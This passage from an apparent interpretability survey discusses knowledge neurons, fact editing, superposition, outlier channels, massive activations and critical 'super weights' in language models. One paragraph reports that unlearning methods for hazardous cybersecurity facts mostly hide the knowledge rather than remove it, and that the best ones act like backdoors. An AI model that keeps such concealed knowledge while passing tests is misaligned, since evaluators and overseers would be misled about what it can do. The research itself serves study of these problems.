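The subject heads give Italy and Rome equal scores, and the other two sources give Italy and France equal scores, so Italy comes out ahead only when the scores are added. Removing the relation heads still leaves Italy ahead, by 3 to 2, so checking only the final answer after this ablation would not reveal their contribution.

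### Knowledge neurons

The earlier claim came from Dai and colleagues, in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021). They gave BERT sentences with a missing word, such as "Paris is the capital of", and used a form of gradient-based attribution to look for MLP neurons that raised the probability of the right answer. *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (Chen, Dejl and Toni, 2025) explains that a neuron's score is the average gradient of the right answer's probability as that neuron's activation rises from zero to its normal value. Because only one neuron changes at a time, each of the ten redundant French neurons in the earlier example would score zero.

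Dai and colleagues kept the high-scoring neurons that recurred when they reworded the sentence, leaving about four per fact. Zeroing these neurons' activations lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling them raised it by 31 per cent.

These results show that a few neurons can measurably affect the recall of a fact, but not that they contain it. A 29 per cent fall could lower the right answer's probability from 50 per cent to 36 per cent, which may still leave it as the model's first choice. The number four also depends partly on the method, because the researchers adjusted a cutoff for each relation until the average lay between two and five. Facts with the same relation shared 1.2 of these neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for facts with different relations, so some of the neurons probably represent the relation.

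Chen and colleagues adapted the method to Llama-2-7B, which has 352,256 neurons. They made each question multiple-choice and gave less weight to neurons that appeared for many questions. They also discarded neurons associated with common words and option letters. About 13 neurons per question remained for school subjects such as biology and geography, and about 15 for facts in six languages. These counts also depend on the fixed number of top-scoring neurons they chose to keep before the last filter.

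Chen and colleagues changed the neurons' activations and divided the effect on the right answer by the effect on unrelated questions. A ratio of 1 means the neurons are not specific to the question.

| Neurons changed | School subjects, boosted | School subjects, suppressed | Languages, boosted | Languages, suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues' method, adapted | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 1.8 |
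| Chen and colleagues' method | 4.4 | 5.6 | 41.2 | 36.0 |

In the school subjects, neurons found by the adapted original method affected unrelated questions as much as the intended one. The newer method did much better, but its highest ratios may not reflect particular facts. The unrelated questions came from other fields, which in the dataset with those ratios presumably means other languages. A neuron that is active only on Japanese text would get a high ratio for every Japanese question, even if it represented no particular fact. Comparing two questions in the same language about different people would be a better test.

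### Finding a fact and changing it

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng and colleagues looked for the layers involved rather than the neurons. Their method, causal tracing, adds noise to the subject's name, which lowers the probability of the right answer. It then restores the original activations at one place in the network and measures how much of that probability returns. Restoring the output of MLP blocks had the largest effect in middle layers, at the last token of the subject. When they edited the weights of one such layer, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, which seemed to confirm that the layer stored the fact.

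In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues edited facts in different layers and found that tracing results were almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers where tracing has the largest effect. But once they knew which layer an edit was in, adding the tracing result for that fact barely improved their predictions of whether the edit would succeed. They also tried other goals, such as erasing a fact or restoring it under noise, and even in the most favourable case tracing explained only about 3 per cent more of the variation in success.

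Editing a layer can change the model's answer even when tracing doesn't identify that layer, which is less puzzling if recall is additive. Suppose layers 15, 16 and 17 each add 2 to the score for Italy. Tracing should find those layers. But someone could edit layer 5 to add 10 to the score for Spain whenever the subject is the Colosseum. If later layers don't cancel that addition, the model will answer "Spain", although layer 5 played no part in recalling Italy. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can control the answer, not that it normally helps to produce it, which is what tracing measures.

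### Athletes and their sports

In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda and colleagues tried to reverse-engineer the first step of recall at the level of individual neurons. They chose a narrow task, in which Pythia 2.8B has to recall whether each of about 1,500 athletes plays basketball, baseball or American football. After a few early layers, the sport can be read from the residual stream at the last token of the athlete's name. The relevant MLP blocks, in layers 2 to 6, have 51,200 neurons in total.

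A model must combine "Michael" and "Jordan" to recall Michael Jordan's sport, because neither name determines it alone. Nanda and colleagues found evidence against the simplest version of the idea that single neurons detect the whole name and add the sport directly, and they did not find another neuron-by-neuron explanation of the look-up. They suggested treating the early layers as a table that turns a multi-token name into a list of attributes, and studying what the model does with the list.

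The result could mean that the neurons recall facts together in a way that no one can interpret by looking at each neuron separately. It could also be due to the limits of the tools available in 2023, or to the model's age, since researchers have found newer models easier to interpret.

### Distributed and still readable

Shone and Dunlap usually had to switch off many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, and those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Several interpretable paths led to the same answer. On their account, a fact spread over many neurons can still be interpretable, because each neuron supplies an understandable part of it.

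The number of neurons that must change to alter an answer depends on how sure the model is, as well as on how widely the fact is spread. Suppose 60 neurons each add 0.05 to the right answer's lead over its nearest rival, for a total lead of 3. Removing the lead would require zeroing all 60. If another part of the model added 2 to the rival's score, the lead would be only 1, and zeroing just over 20 of the same neurons would change the answer. By this measure, a fact the model is sure of will look more distributed than one it is unsure of, even when both use the same number of neurons.

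Facts can share parts. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is in layer 28 of 32, so much of the recall has probably happened before it activates. It contributes the answer both facts need but stores neither fact, and other parts of the model must work out that the answer is "John". Suppressing the neuron would be a poor way to remove only the fact about the password cracker, because it should weaken the Gospel answer too.

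The finding that the neurons represent related concepts calls for some caution, because a search for influential neurons will favour ones whose outputs look related to the answer. A neuron in a late layer can easily affect an answer by adding that answer or something close to it. The neurons that recognised the subject, in much earlier layers, may be much harder to interpret. Separate results for early and late layers would show whether the neurons are interpretable along the whole path or mainly near its end.

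Multiple paths also make knowledge hard to delete. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity. They compared these models' neurons with those of the original models. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, which means a model can fail a test of the facts while still storing them. The methods that generalised best seemed to work somewhat like a backdoor, a mechanism that changes a model's behaviour when the input contains a trigger.

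### Superposed look-up

None of this explains how a model can store more facts than it has neurons. One possible explanation is a superposed look-up, in which every neuron helps recall many unrelated facts. Garcia and colleagues build MLPs that store facts this way by treating the MLPs as Hebbian memories, which store associations by adding up products of patterns. They calculate the weights directly, without gradient descent, and the MLPs work inside transformer blocks.

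A simplified memory shows why this is possible. Let φᵢ be the pattern of neuron activations for subject i, rescaled to length one, and let vᵢ be the vector for the right answer, also of length one. The output weights are

W = v₁φ₁ᵀ + v₂φ₂ᵀ + …

When the model looks up subject j, the output is

Wφⱼ = vⱼ + the sum over other subjects i of (φᵢ · φⱼ)vᵢ.

The first term is the right answer, and the other terms are interference from other facts. With m neurons and d channels in the residual stream, two random activation patterns overlap by about 1/√m and two random answers by about 1/√d. If F facts interfere at random, the typical error in any one answer's score is about √(F/(md)).

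If a layer with 14,000 neurons and 4,000 channels stores 500,000 facts, or about 36 per neuron, the typical error is √(500,000/(14,000 × 4,000)), or about 0.09. The right answer scores about 1 and the highest of the 500,000 wrong ones about 0.5, so recall almost always succeeds. Because of that highest wrong score, the number of weights has to grow with F log F, rather than just F, where F is the number of facts. Garcia and colleagues' construction also achieves this rate. The limits on computing with many overlapping features matter less here, because the layer usually has to look up only one subject at each token.

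Individual neurons in this memory would be nearly meaningless, because each neuron's output vector is a weighted sum of the answers to all the facts. Zeroing one neuron would slightly disturb every answer. Although a fact can't be located in any one neuron, it is still easy to edit without retraining. Adding (v_new − v_old)φⱼᵀ to W replaces the answer for subject j and changes the answers for other subjects by only about 1/√14,000 of that amount, or 0.8 per cent.

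### Combinations of reusable neurons

Linsefors doesn't expect superposition in MLP neurons, but asks how models could then store so many facts. A possible answer is that neurons represent broader concepts, such as "Italian" or "stadium", and the model identifies a subject by which combination of neurons is active. The number of possible combinations grows very quickly. The table assumes 1,000 neurons and 100,000 subjects, with a random combination assigned to each subject.

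| Neurons active for each subject | Possible combinations | Expected pairs of subjects with the same combination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5,000,000 |
| 2 | 499,500 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 166 million | 30 |
| 4 | 41 billion | 0.1 |

Three or four active neurons would be enough to give nearly every subject its own combination if combinations were random, but when neurons represent meaningful concepts, similar subjects share the same combination. For example, thousands of people would activate the neurons for "living", "Italian" and "footballer". The model can use these neurons to recall their nationality and sport, but it needs something else to tell their birthdays apart.

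Two subjects can also interfere with each other when the model reads out the answer, even if they activate different combinations of neurons. Suppose Anna Smith and Ben Jones play tennis, while Anna Jones and Ben Smith play golf, and the model has one neuron for each of the four names. Let a, b, s and j measure how strongly the neurons for Anna, Ben, Smith and Jones favour tennis over golf. The facts require a + s and b + j to be positive, and a + j and b + s to be negative. But the first two sums and the last two both total a + b + s + j, which can't be both positive and negative. The four neurons can therefore identify all four people, but adding their contributions can't give the right sport for everyone. The model needs at least one more neuron that responds to a particular full name, which brings back the look-up that Nanda and colleagues were trying to explain.

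Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that n neurons with one adjustable weight each can generally store arbitrary answers to a yes-or-no question for only about 2n subjects. A thousand neurons can form 166 million combinations of three, enough to give each of 166 million subjects its own combination, but their weights can store arbitrary answers for only about 2,000 subjects.

A network can store much less when some facts follow from others. Suppose a model stores which of 50 countries each of 1,000 towns is in, along with ten facts about each country, such as its language and currency. It can then answer 10,000 questions about the towns from 1,000 links between towns and countries and 500 facts about countries. So networks may seem to store more facts than they have neurons partly because facts that follow from others are counted separately.

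Whether combinations count as superposition depends on what counts as a feature. If "Italian footballer" is only "Italian" plus "footballer", it is not an additional feature. But if later layers have weights that respond specifically to Italian footballers, there is a good case for counting it separately. A sparse autoencoder might give the combination its own entry in either case, so a large dictionary does not show that combinations are separate features.

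### What the evidence favours

Measurements of how much models can memorise are evidence for some kind of shared look-up. Garcia and colleagues cite Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), who trained models on biographies of invented people. The researchers assigned birthdays, employers and other details at random, so the models could not infer one detail from another or predict them by combining broad concepts. The number of facts the models stored still grew with their number of parameters, at close to the best possible rate. But these experiments measured total capacity, so they don't show how readable the neurons were. Ordinary text also contains far more regularities than random biographies do.

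The early layers of the Pythia models provide similar evidence. Besides the unexplained look-up of athletes, the neurons that detected phrases such as "social security" also responded to many unrelated phrases. People's names are phrases too, so the neurons that detect them may do the same.

Results on later processing are easier to explain with reusable neurons. In the simplified memory, an output vector would mix the answers to half a million facts. But Shone and Dunlap could usually interpret what a neuron added, and they rarely found two unrelated concepts in one neuron's output. They also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, though this evidence comes from trained behaviours such as backdoors, not new facts. The broad concepts in Cammarata's smaller image models also fit this explanation, but classifying images rarely requires remembering arbitrary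 associations such as birthdays.

Both explanations could hold in one model, which might use a superposed look-up to recognise a name and reusable neurons to produce the answer. To test this, researchers could teach a model random facts about invented people, then ablate neurons at the last token of each name and at the end of the prompt. If early layers use a superposed look-up, the early neurons that matter for one person should also matter for people with unrelated names and attributes. If late layers use reusable neurons, the late neurons should be shared mainly by people whose answers are related. If the early neurons were shared only by people with similar names or attributes, combinations of reusable neurons would explain the early layers too.

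## Do single channels of the residual stream carry features?

The neurons that recall a fact all write to the same residual stream, and later layers can use only what they read from it. The architecture gives no reason to expect the feature "Italy" to sit in a single channel, where researchers could read or delete it. A few channels behave unusually, but most of these seem to hold a constant or affect the scale of the others rather than represent anything about the text.

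### Why no channel should be special

As noted earlier, rotating the stream leaves a model's outputs unchanged if the weights undo the rotation. If h is the stream's vector, W a matrix that reads from it and R a rotation, then

Wh = (WRᵀ)(Rh).

Normalisation, the rescaling step before each block, doesn't interfere with this, because it rescales the vector by its length, which rotation doesn't change. Many models also multiply each channel by a learned factor at this step, but one can fold these factors into the next weight matrix, as Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) note in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*.

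*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tested this on a model with 200 million parameters. Random rotations barely changed its loss of about 3.02 nats. If the directions of features were unrelated to the channels, a feature of size 1 in a stream with 4,096 channels would typically change each channel by about 1/√4,096, or 0.016.

Rotation also preserves the angles between features. Features can therefore overlap heavily whether or not any of them lies along a single channel.

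### How overlap changes with width

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used overlap between feature directions to explain why wider models have lower loss. They trained the ReLU output model on features of unequal frequency and adjusted weight decay, a training term that shrinks weights, to control how many features it represented. When the model stored only the most frequent features, its loss depended on how common the missing ones were. When it stored all of them in overlapping directions, the loss was inversely proportional to the width m for a wide range of frequency distributions, because typical overlaps shrink as 1/√m and squared overlaps therefore shrink as 1/m.

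They then measured overlap in language models from four families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature whose direction was its row in the final weight matrix, which turns the stream into a score for each possible next token. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, and the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/m^0.91.

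The overlaps show that tokens share dimensions, but not that training arranged their directions carefully. For 50,000 tokens and 4,000 channels, random directions have an average squared overlap of 0.00025, close to the lowest possible average of 0.00023. How the loss changes with width is more informative. A token's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so a model that stored only the most common tokens would improve very slowly as it got wider. Real models improve much faster, but wider models are usually deeper too, and Liu and colleagues accept that processing in the layers also contributes to the loss.

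### Channels of unusual size

Some channels stand out, contrary to the rotation argument. Tim Dettmers reported that a few channels in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than those in any other channel. Elhage and colleagues found the same kind of outliers in their smaller model, where 20 to 60 of the 1,280 channels in a typical layer exceeded a threshold at least once in the test text.

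To detect special channels without a threshold, they calculated the kurtosis across the channels of each token's vector. If features have random directions, the channel values should follow a normal distribution, whose kurtosis is 3. If one of 1,280 channels is 20 times as large as the rest, the kurtosis is about 74. The model's kurtosis was far above 3, but after a random rotation it was almost exactly 3.

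The researchers then tested two possible causes. Standard layer normalisation treats the channels slightly differently from other directions, but the outliers remained when they used a version that doesn't. Limited numerical precision might also favour keeping large and small values in separate channels. To test this, they trained models with fixed random rotations between the layers and the stream. With one rotation shared by all layers, the outliers appeared in the layers' own coordinates and not in the stream. With a different rotation at every point where a layer reads or writes, they almost disappeared. Outliers therefore seem to build up when layers share axes during training. The rotated models reached essentially the same loss, so the model doesn't need the outliers.

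### The case against Adam

The main remaining possible cause was Adam, the usual training algorithm. Plain gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient. Adam also divides each weight's change by the typical recent size of that weight's gradient, so its steps depend on the choice of axes. For a gradient of (1, 0), Adam's first step changes the first weight by the learning rate and leaves the second unchanged. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (0.71, 0.71), and Adam changes both weights by the learning rate, which makes the step 41 per cent longer.

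Elhage and colleagues attributed the outliers to Adam only tentatively, because they had not trained a model without it. In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained a 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with and without Adam. With Adam, the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100. With gradient descent plus momentum, it stayed near 0, though training took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is strong evidence that Adam causes the outliers in small models, but how it does so is still unclear.

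Adam-style algorithms are still the most common in pretraining, according to *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026). *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) looked at 28 of the highest-scoring language models and found that every disclosed training algorithm was a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with Muon, which adjusts whole weight matrices. Rotating the axes just rotates Muon's step. If Adam is responsible for outlier channels, models trained with Muon should have fewer of them, though perhaps not none, because Muon training still uses AdamW for some parameters. The kurtosis test could check this.

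### Massive activations

Some channels have extreme values at only a few tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports values above 2,000 in Llama 2 7B, where the median size is 0.2. They occur in two channels, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Neither channel is among the model's ten outlier channels by Dettmers's definition, which are large at many tokens.

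The values of these massive activations hardly depend on the text. The largest averaged 2,557 across 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 141. Setting the massive activations to zero at the layer where they first appear reduced average accuracy on five tests from 69 to 37 per cent, slightly below the 40 per cent expected from guessing. Setting each one to its average instead didn't change accuracy.

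Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced how models produce and use these very large values. One or two early blocks add them to the residual stream, where they stay through the middle layers until late blocks cancel them. Over 98 per cent of the vocabulary triggers them in first position, so a token's position matters far more than its meaning. Normalisation then makes the first token's vector nearly identical for every text. For example, if two of 4,096 channels hold 2,557 and −1,507, normalisation reduces them to about 55 and −32, and shrinks a typical value of 0.2 to 0.004. Attention heads can use this nearly constant vector as a default target, called an attention sink.

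Zeroing the two values therefore affects every other channel. If the others were all about 0.2, normalisation would scale them to about 1, more than 200 times their usual size after normalisation. Later layers would then receive a vector unlike any they received in training.

### Feature, constant or scale

The table compares three invented channels. The first is 5 on French text and 0 on other text. The second is always 100, and later layers rely on that constant. The third varies between 50 and 150 for reasons unrelated to language, and matters only because normalisation divides the other channels by the length of the residual stream vector, which this channel largely determines.

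| Change to the channel | Feature | Constant | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | Harms French text | Harms all text | Harms all text |
| Set to its average | Harms French text | No effect | Makes other channels too large or too small |
| Copy its value from a French text into an English one | Shifts predictions towards French | No effect | Resizes other channels without favouring French |

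Someone who zeroed the constant channel and tested only arithmetic could mistake it for an arithmetic channel, just as someone who tested only maths would misclassify the universal attention head in Llama 3.1 8B. Catastrophic damage from zeroing the channel shows that the trained model relies on it having roughly its usual value. Showing that a task is localised there would also require evidence that the channel varies with something relevant to the task, and that changing it within its normal range affects that task more than others.

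*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the zero and average tests on 18 models. The table gives the perplexity of six of them on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Model | Original | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
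| OLMo 7B (July 2024) | 7.14 | 15,550 | 7.14 |
| Falcon 2 11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

Massive activations act as constants in all six models, but only some of the models break without them. OLMo 2 7B had none by the usual definition, but other recent model families still have them. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that they arise in a single layer of Qwen3-4B, and that the resulting vector points in nearly the same direction for different inputs.

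A model may collapse without its massive activations even though it could have learned to work without them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different forms of normalisation. Adding a normalisation step after each block reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 and slightly improved perplexity, from 10.1 to 9.8. The model still had almost as many attention sinks, but *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that removing massive activations from already trained models can eliminate the sinks. Such ablations show what a particular trained model relies on, but retraining is needed to show whether a model could have learned to work differently.

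### One weight that wrecks a model

Zeroing a single weight can badly damage some models. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that zeroing one weight in an early layer of the original Llama 7B lowered average accuracy from 70 to 35 per cent. Zeroing 7,000 of the other largest weights lowered it by about one point. The critical weight connects neuron 7,003 to channel 3,968, so it is one entry in that neuron's output vector.

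This weight helps create the massive activation, which shrinks by 75 per cent without it. Restoring the activation recovered only about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy, so the weight also matters in other ways. The damage was not specific to one subject. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81 per cent, while the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9 per cent.

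Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, reproduced the collapse in five models using the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed. In five others, including Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 9B, zeroing the two largest weights had no measurable effect. But they chose these weights by size, whereas Yu and colleagues had looked for the weights that create activation spikes, so newer models may still have critical weights. Llama 3.2 3B does depend on its massive activations. *Float8@2bits* (2026), a compression method, still screens Llama 3.1 8B and several Qwen3 models for such weights.

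Mixture-of-experts models also vary in whether they depend on a few critical weights. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts are critical to these models. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, looked for single critical weights in several such models. All had activation spikes, but zeroing the candidate weights stopped only the Qwen3 model from producing coherent text.

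General damage can look selective if one test is more sensitive than another. Zeroing two weights in OLMo-7B raised perplexity from 9.6 to 42,024, yet accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73 to 61 per cent. Wesel's damaged Qwen3 model also still did better than guessing on multiple-choice questions while writing nonsense. A model can still choose the best of four given answers after damage that ruins its free text, so comparing the two tests could wrongly suggest that the weights store an ability to write.

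Training also suggests that these weights don't store a skill. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 largest weights of OLMo-1B on the science test, accuracy fell from 61 to 26 per cent, about the level of guessing. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same type of layer raised accuracy from 61 to 64 per cent.

### A classification task in one channel

A single channel can also carry information about a task. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned eight small models on five tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a film review is positive. They then predicted the answer from whether the value of the highest-variance channel was above a threshold.

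| Model | Average accuracy, full model | Average accuracy, one channel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.9% | 79.7% |
| ALBERT | 85.4% | 80.1% |
| Pythia-410M | 84.7% | 75.0% |
| BERT | 83.6% | 69.4% |
| RoBERTa | 88.2% | 71.2% |

In GPT-2, this channel clearly carries the answer, since a constant couldn't separate positive reviews from negative ones. But other channels may carry it too. On one task, using BERT's highest-variance channel alone lost 23 per cent of the full model's accuracy, while using its fifth-largest outlier alone lost less than 1 per cent. In some models, any one of several channels was enough, much like the ten neurons that all copied one French signal. Also, after fine-tuning, the final vector has to convey only one yes-or-no answer, whereas a language model's stream has to support predictions about any text.

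Like any probe, the threshold doesn't show that the model uses the channel. To test that, researchers would compare the channel with random directions of similar variance and swap its value between positive and negative reviews. The same tests on outlier channels in current models, without fine-tuning, would show whether any of those channels carry features in ordinary text. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that features found by sparse autoencoders align with outlier channels, but they give no figures.
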